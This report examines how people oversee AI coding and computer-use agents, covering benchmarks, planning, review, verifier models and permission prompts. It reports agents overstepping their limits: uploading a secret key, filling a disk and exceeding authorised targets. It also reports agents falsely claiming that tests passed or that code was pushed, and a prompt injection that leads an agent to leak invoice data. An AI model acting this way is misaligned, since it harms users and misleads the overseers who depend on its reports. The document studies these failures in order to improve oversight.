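The first and last rows match real task lengths. Agents needed about 30 steps per task on the original OSWorld benchmark, and Opus 4.7 averaged 318 on *OSWorld 2.0* when it took one action at a time. Halving the error rate to 0.5% without any repair would raise the middle row only to 61%. To reach 90% over 318 steps, an agent with the original 1% error rate would have to repair about 97% of its errors.

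This is an illustration, not a model of any actual agent, since many errors are harmless and real errors are not independent. An agent that misreads the invoice task at the start will make many related mistakes, and its checks may rely on the same misreading, so it will catch far fewer than nine in ten. A typing slip is easier to catch because the next error message usually reveals it. High repair rates are therefore more plausible in the tracking layer than in the layers above it.

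### Measured reliability on long tasks

Computer-use agents do well on short tasks. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed a success rate of 86.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, working only through the screen. According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), several developers report scores above the human level on OSWorld-Verified.

The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, against about two minutes in the original. Graders check each finished task at an average of 27 points, so an agent can earn partial credit without completing a task. In June 2026 the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the credit and completed 20.6% of the tasks. Scores have risen quickly since then. Steel's leaderboard, *osworld 2*, lists Claude Fable 5.1 with 77.9% of the credit and 41.7% of tasks completed. Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading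 for that run, so the figures are not directly comparable. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists five other models with 62% to 71% of the credit.

Other tests cover office software and coding. *OpenComputer* (2026) tests agents on ordinary desktop programs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes Agents' Last Exam, which has more than a thousand tasks from experts in 55 professional fields and graders that compare an agent's finished files with hidden reference answers. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* lists recent scores for that exam and for two coding tests, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench CLI. In Terminal-Bench, agents do software engineering from a command line. In SWE-bench CLI, they must make changes across several files of open-source projects.

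| Test | Agent or model | Credit for parts of tasks | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (short tasks) | Claude Fable 5 | – | 86.0% |
| OpenComputer | GPT-5.4 | 88.4% | 68.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, later release | Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, modified | Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam 1.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 47.5% |
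| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | – | 65.8% |
| SWE-bench CLI | Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 16.6% |

The two coding scores for Opus 5.5 are 65.8% and 16.6%, so no single number describes how reliable coding agents are. Scores depend a lot on the tasks and on how strictly graders define success.

The gap between partial and complete success is what one would expect if agents get most steps right and leave a few errors unrepaired. If 27 checks per task each failed independently at the rate implied by Simular Sai's 73%, the agent would complete almost no tasks. It completed more than a quarter, so its errors are far from independent and must cluster, with some tasks going well throughout and others going badly in many places.

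Agents also do worse on tasks that take people longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But 44% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour were still hard for the agents, often because they involved a moving interface or a visual check.

Agents have become faster as well as more accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch announcement reports that the model scored 72.6% on *OSWorld 2.0* at about 40 minutes per task, in a test that simulated real delays. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task.

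Agents seem to do best on long tasks when a machine can check each step. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means writing it in a language that a computer can verify, so every mistake produces an error message. Anthropic also reports that the models helped engineers complete software migrations that were otherwise infeasible. These are selected successes and don't show how often the models succeed, but the proof in particular fits the idea that good feedback matters as much as a capable model in making long runs possible.

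### Typical failures

An agent that repeats a failing action has lost control at the regulating layer, since each attempt on its own may be well formed. Harnesses handle this differently. Gemini CLI aborts the run after five identical tool calls, and after 30 passes it also has a model check periodically for loops. Hermes warns the model after two identical failures and can halt after eight, but the halt is off by default. Claude Code and Codex CLI have no loop detector.

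In the *OSWorld 2.0* runs, almost every model spent less than 2% of its activity on plain repetition. Wavering between approaches was more common. MiniMax M3 switched between the interface and code more than the other models did, and it scored zero on 45% of the tasks.

Drift is harder to detect because every step can look reasonable. When a session grows longer than the model can read at once, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. Claude Code does this when the message list comes within about 13,000 tokens (fragments of words) of the limit, and then restores up to five files. A summary of the invoice session might keep the function names but lose the instruction not to touch the stored records. Mistral Vibe guards against this by restoring the user's earlier messages alongside the summary.

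Agents in *OSWorld 2.0* lost exact amounts and attachments while filling in an expense claim, and in a purchasing task they kept following an old budget rule after a chat message had replaced it. They spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from and repairing errors. Newer models complete more tasks, but OpenAI writes in *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) that it is still exploring how to train models to check their work against the original requirements.

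Six of the eleven harnesses in the study by Barbaste and colleagues include instructions against unrequested changes. Mistral Vibe's prompt, for example, includes the warning "Redundant-looking code may be load-bearing." These instructions show that developers expect the problem, but not how often it occurs. OpenAI has dropped such instructions from its newest Codex prompts, and Barbaste and colleagues suggest that newer models have learned the rule in training.

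Instructing a model to follow a rule is also less reliable than enforcing the rule in code. According to the description given to the model, OpenCode's edit tool fails unless the model has read the file first, but nothing in the tool's code enforces this.

An agent using a computer may make unrequested changes that nobody sees in the final result. One agent in *OSWorld 2.0* uploaded a project together with a secret key. Another downloaded 372 megabytes of audio to a machine with about 398 megabytes free and filled the disk. A third repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of 216 runs.

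OpenAI tested whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test doesn't measure small unrequested edits during ordinary work.

### What people still do at these layers

People still write some code by hand, such as the manual fixes in Park and colleagues' study. A developer who sees the correct line may find it faster to type it than to describe it to the agent. The developer then does the tracking for that line, while the agent may continue to choose the steps around it.

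Credentials often stay with people by design. Before each command, Gemini CLI removes anything that looks like a token, key or password from the settings the command can read. If a command needs one, someone has to make it available. In the toner example, the manager may have to log in to the supplier's site before the agent can do anything there.

People also keep control of some steps whose effects reach beyond their own machine. None of the prompts that Barbaste and colleagues examined allows an agent to push code to a shared server unasked. In April, none of the prompts that mentioned commits, which record changes in the project's history, allowed an agent to make them unasked either. By July, Mistral had begun to tell its agent how to commit, and OpenAI's newest prompts no longer mentioned commits.

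Manual tests cover what automatic checks miss, such as whether the invoice page looks right or a confirmation message makes sense to a customer. This work is shrinking, since OpenAI lists checking a website's features and testing software among the uses of GPT-6 Astra. When a result can be checked automatically, practitioners already tend to leave people out of the check. Macedo classified fifty reusable agent loops from a public library, and only one relied mainly on a person to verify the result.

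Some steps can't be completed properly because only a person has the missing fact. In the weaker runs of an *OSWorld 2.0* task based on a visa document, the agent submitted an incomplete application instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence. People also sometimes have to recognise that an agent is stuck. OpenCode pauses after three identical tool calls and lets the user decide whether the repetition is a mistake, while Claude Code users have to notice the repetition themselves.

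## Who makes the plan and checks progress

The monitoring layer includes drafting the plan, comparing the state of the work with where it should be, noticing that the plan no longer fits, and reviewing the result. A Claude Code user makes such a comparison when they notice that the agent keeps repeating a failing command. People and agents share this layer more than any other, and developers disagree about how much of it a person can safely give up. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, one developer describes reading and approving every line an agent writes. Another would treat the source code "as a complete black box" if people could guarantee that the tests captured what they wanted.

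### Drafting the plan

Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu of Microsoft interviewed those two and 15 other experienced developers in July and August 2025, for about an hour each. Sixteen of the 17 used agents several times a week, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four forms of oversight. They acknowledge that these categories partly reflect the interview plan, because the questions followed the same order.

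| Form of oversight | When | Examples | How much of it participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Before giving the task | Settings, lists of forbidden actions, standing instructions | From long preparation to leaving the defaults |
| Co-planning | Before the agent starts work | Drafting a plan, splitting the task, supplying some code | A lot, often over several rounds |
| Real-time monitoring | During the run | Reading action logs, pausing the agent | Very little |
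| Post hoc review | After the run | Reading code changes, running tests | The most discussed form |

"Real-time monitoring" here means watching a run. ECOM's monitoring layer also includes co-planning and much of the review after a run.

Participants questioned the agent's drafts, asking, for example, why it wanted two classes or why it had arranged the folders a certain way. They also split large tasks into pieces they could test separately, which leaves fewer decisions open. One developer explained that an agent may make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere. Another developer had agents research the problem, questioned them until the context seemed sufficient, and then had a final agent write the prompt that started the coding. In that case, the agents did most of the drafting and the developer decided when the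 draft was good enough.

Participants often didn't know in advance how much detail an agent needed, or when spelling everything out would take more effort than the agent saved.

A plan also can't include what the person hasn't found out yet. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, a research interface in which a computer-use agent drafts a plan and the user can edit it before the work begins. One task was to put a pizza in an online basket. Five participants had agreed to a sensible plan but wanted to add dishes once they saw what was on offer.

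There may also be more than one plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 real coding sessions, 83% of them from Claude Code. In 535 sessions the agent wrote both a structured task list and prose plans, which agreed only weakly (an average score of 0.275, where 1 is full agreement). Task lists typically came early and broke down the user's request, while prose plans typically came after the agent had read some code and covered the next few steps. A developer who approves the task list for the invoice bug may therefore never see the more detailed plan for correcting the totals.

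### Watching the work

Most of the 17 developers never deliberately read an agent's reasoning while it worked, and the few who looked usually skimmed it. They relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long. One had noticed that an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for after half an hour to an hour. Correcting an agent midway often failed, so another developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

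Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that participants watched so little because they had split the work into small tasks, which agents finished quickly. This limits how well the finding generalizes, as does the sample. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, and the participants generally had generous computing budgets and early access to new features. The study doesn't show whether people would watch an agent that works for an afternoon, or whether watching would help.

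Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that it would, given how agents work now. An agent produces reasoning, tool calls, revised plans and results faster than anyone can read them, and spreads them over several components. When decisions become routine, people slip into quick judgements and find it hard to switch back to careful ones. Mitchell and colleagues also expect the problem to grow with use, drawing on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures.

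Much of this position paper's evidence comes from older automation and chatbots, so it leaves open how large the effect is for agents. Passi also took part in the interview study and co-wrote Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer which argues that users can intervene meaningfully only if they know and see enough to act before small divergences become serious failures. The three works are consistent but not independent.

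Running several agents at once makes it still harder to keep up. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation who regularly work this way. Running three sessions at a time was most common. People tiled their screens with terminal windows, watched for the spinning icon that shows an agent is busy, and kept notes on what each agent was doing. One said of the notes, "I'm not looking at code." The interviewees still forgot what they had asked for, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer for some time.

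The researchers then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, that works alongside a developer's usual coding agents. Before the work starts, it flags tasks that depend on each other or would change the same file. While the agents work, it records each session and shows on one dashboard which agents are running, have finished or need attention. Sixteen developers each did two sets of six small coding tasks, one with the tool and one without, in balanced order. They rated their experience from 1 to 7.

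| Average result | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Having a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeding in redirecting an agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Tasks finished per minute rose by 63%. The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. With sixteen people, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in control, but it would probably have shown one as large as the gain in awareness.

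A dashboard of this kind shows whether an agent is still working, but not whether its work is good. The experiment hardly addressed quality, since participants didn't have to review or merge any code. The dashboard's summaries also come from models that read the recorded sessions, including the agents' own descriptions of what they did. One of the two participants who did not prefer the tool was afraid of giving up control and reported "not thinking as hard".

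### When the plan stops fitting

Plans often go wrong through no one's fault. An agent looking for the invoice bug may find that the cause is a time-zone setting the plan never mentioned. The plan then has to change, and if the developer isn't watching, the agent will be the one to change it.

To measure how often agents depart from their plans, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced every planned step and every logged action to one of six types, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then defined divergence as

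1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

where *P* is the sequence of planned steps, |*P*| is its length, *L* is the sequence of actions in the log, and LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that occurs in both in the same order. Suppose the agent plans to read a function, run a test that reproduces the bug, write the correction and run the test again. The log contains two reads, a write and a run. The longest common series is read, write, run, so three of the four planned steps took place in order and divergence is 0.25. The missing step is the one that would have shown that the test could detect the bug at all.

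Average divergence was 0.36 across the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. These figures are rough. With only six types, some departures are missed, since an agent that reads the wrong file still counts as following its plan. But a language model extracted the prose plans, and in a hand-checked sample about a fifth of the steps it listed were not in the text, which makes agents seem to follow their plans less closely than they did.

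Developers were about as likely to change or remove the agent's code later when the agent had departed from its plan as when it had followed it (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). This suggests that leaving the plan was not a sign of failure, although later edits are an imperfect measure of quality because developers can only correct what they notice. The result fits ECOM, in which revising a plan is part of staying in control, as when a driver takes a detour around a closed road. But if the agent changes course without mentioning it, the developer who approved the original plan may not know that the agent is no longer following it.

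### Reviewing the result

The 17 developers found an agent's code slower to read than their own, and after each correction they felt they had to reread everything, because the agent might have changed something else. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts the developers used instead.

Developers assumed the agent's plan accurately described its work, and checked the plan instead of the code. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed code, explanations and summaries of changes, expecting to notice any problems. They trusted the agent most readily in areas they knew least about. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the answers matched.

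Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to an impossible amount of material. That seems fair, since developers can't realistically review everything. But the shortcuts share a weakness, because the plan, the explanations and often the tests come from the agent whose work the developer is checking. If that agent wrongly concludes that it may correct the invoice dates, its plan will include the step, its summary will describe the step as part of the fix, and its tests will pass.

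In older automation, engineers designed the displays. A car's fuel gauge takes its reading from the tank, and the steering and cruise control can't alter it. With an agent, the person on the monitoring layer usually gets information through the agent itself. Even an agent with no tendency to deceive will leave things out, and it can be wrong about what it has achieved.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that an agent's final message referred to 9.4% of the actions in the session log on average. The share is low mostly because the messages are short. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical message made four claims, each of which could match at most one action, so it could cover about 7% at best. Short messages are reasonable, but the choice of what to include is more worrying. About a third of the claims concerned outcomes, such as a fixed bug, which a reader can't check against any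 single action. The researchers also compared 99 claims with the logs by hand and found that some had no supporting action.

| The agent's claim | What the session log contains |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Text searches through the test files, but no test run |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File reads, three edits and a status check, but no push |
| "Created PR #117." (a request to merge code) | Checks on an automated build, but no command that creates such a request |

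Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether these messages resemble the plan more than the work. Their index is the share of the message's steps that fit the plan in order minus the share that fit the log. In the invoice example, the agent might report that it reproduced the bug with a test, corrected the calculation and ran the test again. All three steps fit the plan and two fit the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The index was above zero in 38.7% of sessions and rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). The researchers conclude that when an agent abandons its plan, its report drifts back towards the plan.

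Part of that correlation follows from the definitions. If every planned step occurs in the log in order, then anything in the message that fits the plan must also fit the log, and the index can't be positive. The further the log departs from the plan, the higher the index can go. So the correlation overstates the drift, though drift may well be real. The table of claims doesn't depend on the index, and it is enough reason for a developer to doubt a message that matches the plan perfectly.

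Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested which errors people catch when they check a computer-use agent's work. In their first study, participants and agent together got the wrong answer in ten of twelve completed attempts to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets. In six of these, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and three participants noticed. In a pizza-ordering task, one participant believed the agent's log, which said it had added three items to the basket, although the basket in the browser held only two.

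The researchers next tried three ways of summarising a finished run. People rejected 39% of wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when given a short text with linked evidence, and 65% when given a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The ranking is tentative because the tasks differed between the three designs. People's reasons for accepting wrong answers are more informative than the ranking. They often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which is the first of the developers' shortcuts in another setting.

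A third study put the checklist into a full interface and compared it with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, half with each interface. They judged 35 of 48 correctly with the ordinary interface and 37 of 48 with the new one, which is no real improvement. They found errors faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. With so few participants, the size of that rise is very uncertain. It probably happened because the researchers had filled in the checklist from the agent's own record, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met received a green tick.

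The person who ordered toner has even less to review than the developer, who can at least compare the code before and after. For *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) interviewed 16 people about OpenClaw, a personal agent that can run programs, install extensions and change settings on a user's computer. Interviewees were often unsure whether they could tell what an agent had changed, and they doubted that uninstalling it would remove everything it left behind. Across technical backgrounds, they wanted to be able to audit a task afterwards as well as see warnings beforehand. They had been shown mock-ups of such audit screens, which may have encouraged that answer, and some knew these agents only from tutorials or the news.

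### Tests

A test result doesn't depend on the agent's description of its work if the result comes from somewhere other than the agent's message. A program that runs the tests after the agent has stopped and reports "All tests pass" provides evidence, whereas the same words in the agent's closing message are only a claim.

Even tests that were really run can miss wrong behaviour. For *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built 500 small code changes, five in each of 100 software projects, that contradict the project's documentation but pass its existing tests. In one illustration, a program that should score answers by exact match scores them by similarity of meaning instead. The researchers selected the changes for this property, so the set can't show how often agents make such errors, but it does show how much wrong behaviour a respectable test suite can miss.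 In the invoice task, a test of monthly totals would still pass if the agent had rewritten the dates. The tests would catch the change only if somebody had also written one to check that the stored invoices stay the same.

Passing tests is also weak evidence that a team can use the code. The forum post *AI agents and painted facades* cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which agents often wrote working code that was hard to use because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality.

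The developer who would treat the source code as a black box still requires people to review the test cases and take full responsibility for them. This moves the person's effort from reading code to deciding what counts as correct, which is reasonable when people can write down the criteria and a machine can check them. If the agent writes the tests and nobody reads them, the tests check the code only against the agent's own understanding of the task.

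### Logs that the agent does not write

The harness logs tool calls as they happen, and the agent does not write any of the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could catch the missing test run only because they had this log. They propose that interfaces link each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it, and mark claims that have no such action. A developer would then see at a glance that no action verified the claim "All tests pass". Interfaces could also show which planned steps do not appear in the log.

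People are unlikely to read raw logs, so the record needs organising. Peng and Li's prototype, AgentTrace, arranges it by time, by the files and services the agent touched, by the permissions it used, by what prompted each action, and by what remains changed at the end. One interviewee asked for a summary of "what is still there now", which is different from a list of actions. For a manager, that summary would include a browser still logged in to the supplier's site. Peng and Li report that the prototype helped people understand an agent's behaviour and spot anomalies in prepared scenarios. This is encouraging, but prepared scenarios are very different from daily use.

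Software can also watch the record while the agent works. *CURA* (2026) describes an alarm for computer-use agents that reads screenshots and records of the agent's calls and combines several kinds of warning sign into a running total of risk. In the standard form of this technique, the total after step *t* is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

where *x*ₜ is the risk score of the latest step and *k* is an allowance for ordinary steps. A single odd click soon fades from the total, while a series of slightly odd ones adds up until it crosses a threshold and sets off the alarm. *CURA* sets the threshold by a statistical procedure that limits how often the alarm goes off without cause. A limit on false alarms is not a limit on missed failures. Signals that work for any task also can't reveal that the agent has smoothly ordered the wrong cartridge, because nothing about the clicks would look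 unusual.

### A second model as verifier

A log shows what happened but not whether it mattered, and people have least time for making that judgement. An obvious idea is to give the job to a second model. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried this on a small scale by having a model decide whether the log supported each claim in an agent's message. In the sample of 99 claims, the model found 67% supported, while the researchers, reading the same logs, found 36%. Agreement was little better than chance (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and most of the model's errors favoured the agent. The researchers discarded the measure. The model was a small one from 2025, from the same family as most of the agents it judged.

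Sun and colleagues tested eight newer models on three harder jobs. The models had to find important behaviour that a project's requirements left open, explain the 500 hidden code changes, and read 100 real coding sessions to pick out the decision the user later objected to. The sessions are from the same public collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. Each model worked once from the original material and once from a version that a fixed procedure had organised into linked groups of evidence. The ranges run from the weakest model to the strongest, and a perfect score is 1.

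| The verifier's job | Original material | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Find what the requirements left open | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| Explain a hidden change in behaviour | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| Identify the decision the user objected to | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |
| Point to at least one correct piece of evidence for it | 0.34–0.55 | 0.37–0.61 |

Even the best verifier failed to point to the right evidence in about four sessions out of ten. For three of the models working from the original sessions, the average score on the last job fell from 0.67 in the shortest third of sessions to 0.42 in the longest third, where people most need help. Other models graded the first three jobs, which is a slight concern given how the model judge did in the other study, but a simple rule graded the fourth and the results were similar. The eight verifiers did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 models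 or Anthropic's Fable models, so current verifiers may well do better.

A verifier that misses four problems in ten can still be useful, as long as nobody assumes that work it doesn't flag is correct. It helps most when its errors differ from the agent's, so a second copy of the same model that misreads the task in the same way adds very little. For the same reason, the developer who felt reassured when two agents agreed had only weak evidence if both had learned from similar data and received the same ambiguous prompt.

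Sun and colleagues also built their evidence tool into OpenAI's Codex, where it made the agent stop at set points and review its work against the record. They describe five research tasks in which Codex alone had failed to mention a serious problem and Codex with the tool disclosed it. In one, the agent's checks of a connection to an outside service had all passed only because they reused a stored response. In another, data from the validation set had leaked into training and produced an apparent improvement. In the simplest case, the plan asked for better accuracy and better recall (the share of relevant items that a system finds) without ranking them. The review caught the omission before the work went further, Codex asked the user which mattered more, and the user chose accuracy. Because these five cases were chosen successes, they can't show how often the tool works, and the agent was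 still reviewing its own work, though with better evidence.

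## Approving and interrupting an agent's actions

A permission system holds back an agent's action until a person, a rule or another model allows it, whereas a model that reviews finished work can only report that something went wrong. The best-known kind of permission system is the permission prompt, which asks a person to approve the action. In 2026 Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, made a second model the default approver.

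### Prompts, rules and sandboxes

Claude Code has six permission modes, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes in detail.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files, commands that only read | The user approves or refuses each one |
| Accept edits | Also edits and simple file commands inside the project folder | The user approves or refuses each one |
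| Plan | Reading and exploring | No edits until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading, and edits inside the project folder | A second model, the classifier, allows or blocks them |
| Don't ask | Whatever someone approved in advance | The harness refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few extreme actions still bring up a prompt or a refusal |

Users can add rules to a mode. An allow rule approves a kind of action in advance, an ask rule requires a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the action in every mode, even when the user has switched off the other checks.

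A deny rule is more reliable than an instruction in the conversation. Suppose the developer with the invoice bug works in auto mode and writes "don't touch the stored invoices". The classifier treats that as a reason to block commands that would change them. But the restriction exists only in the conversation, which the classifier rereads at every check, so it can lapse if the harness summarises a long session and drops the message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

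OpenAI builds Codex's controls in two layers. The sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy determines when it must ask for permission. OpenAI lists three common policies: the agent asks before running any command outside a trusted set, works freely in the sandbox and asks before going beyond it, or never asks. A good sandbox makes most prompts unnecessary, since a command that can't reach anything valuable needs little review. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

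OpenAI is more cautious when the agent works on the screen. A request to visit a new website can go to an automatic reviewer, but when Codex wants to operate another application, the prompt still goes to the user. Claude Code has a related safeguard for tools from outside services. A tool's maker can mark it as needing the user's own response, and Claude Code then shows a prompt even if the user has pre-approved the tool.

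An online shop could mark its ordering tool this way, and the manager would see the toner order before it went through. If the agent orders through the shop's web page instead, the harness receives a click at a screen position. Confirmation then depends largely on the model identifying the click as a purchase.

### What an approver needs to know

Approval is feedforward control at the tracking layer, in which a person allows or blocks one action before it runs. But judging that action often requires knowing the agent's plan and goal, which the prompt may not show. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a careful approver has to keep in mind the agent's plan, goals, current state and past actions at each prompt.

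*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A hostile instruction hidden in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it later asks permission to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the tool is ordinary and the file name looks harmless. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file and remembers the original restriction can see that the answer should be no.

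Eighty volunteers acted as approvers, 20 for each of four versions of the prompt. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, half of them forbidden.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action, with file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
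| Also the user's instruction and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Showing the exact file and recipient cut approvals of forbidden requests by about 12 percentage points. Adding the instruction and the earlier steps, which belong to the layers above the action, cut them by another 11 points. The gain from arranging the facts better is uncertain and may be zero. When a violation ran through several intermediate files, participants approved 7 of 30 requests with each of the two fuller prompts. Half the requests were forbidden, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than a developer normally has.

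Fuller prompts take longer to review. At these speeds, a hundred approvals a day would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 with the best version. That is a reason to ask for approval rarely and show a lot each time, but most products ask often and show little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* notes that the typical prompt is one raw command on a single line, while the most informative displays accompany file edits and plans. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 31 in which the user had approved a command without being able to tell what it would do. Approving a short command that starts a script authorises everything in the script.

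People try to check an agent's permission requests against the task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About two thirds said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and nearly as many said they looked more closely at unexpected requests. So they have to judge requests against their own mental picture of the task.

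People seem to push back more on plans than on individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents and 3% of individual permission requests. Rejecting a plan is the normal way to ask for changes and wastes little work, and most single commands are harmless, so not all of the gap reflects better judgement.

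### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to them. As evidence, writers on agents often cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of permission prompts. Its source, the engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives neither the sample nor the period. By August 2026, Anthropic's figure was 97%.

Neither number is proof that people are careless. If 2% of requests should be refused, a perfect reviewer approves 98%, only slightly fewer than someone who approves everything without reading. Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it also thinks the rate suggests reflexive clicking.

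Anthropic commissioned an experiment that can separate the two. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

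Testers working in an artificial environment had nothing of their own to lose, so a developer guarding a live database would presumably do better. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The drop over a session is consistent with fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace manual approval. But the rate is so low that the result would probably hold even with a fair amount of bias.

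People describe themselves more favourably. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

Tired users also remove the prompts. Of the 290 reports of file damage, 80 involved a user who had let the agent act without asking. In June 2026, Anthropic counted the rules in its users' settings and found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It put the share whose rules allow any command at 5%, and the share whose rules are nearly as broad at another 43%.

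Asking for approval more often can therefore make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request. In the model, the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the risky actions, because a reviewer who receives all of them starts approving without checking. This finding comes from a simulation and depends on how fast people tire, but the testers' results are consistent with it.

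### Anthropic's study of autonomy

The best data on what people do instead of approving come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The paper analyzes complete sessions from Claude Code, which people use overwhelmingly for programming, and 998,481 individual tool calls from thousands of customers of Anthropic's public API, without the surrounding sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so they had Claude classify them and checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

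One measure of how independently Claude Code works is the length of a turn, which runs from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly.

| Measure | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions on full auto-approve | About 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
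| Claude Code turns the user interrupted | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Other companies' tool calls with some human involvement | 67% (most complex tasks) | 87% (simplest tasks) |

Experienced users interrupted the agent more than new users did, and they also made more use of auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without permission prompts. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each action and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, supervision moves from the tracking layer to the layers above it, and from feedforward to feedback control.

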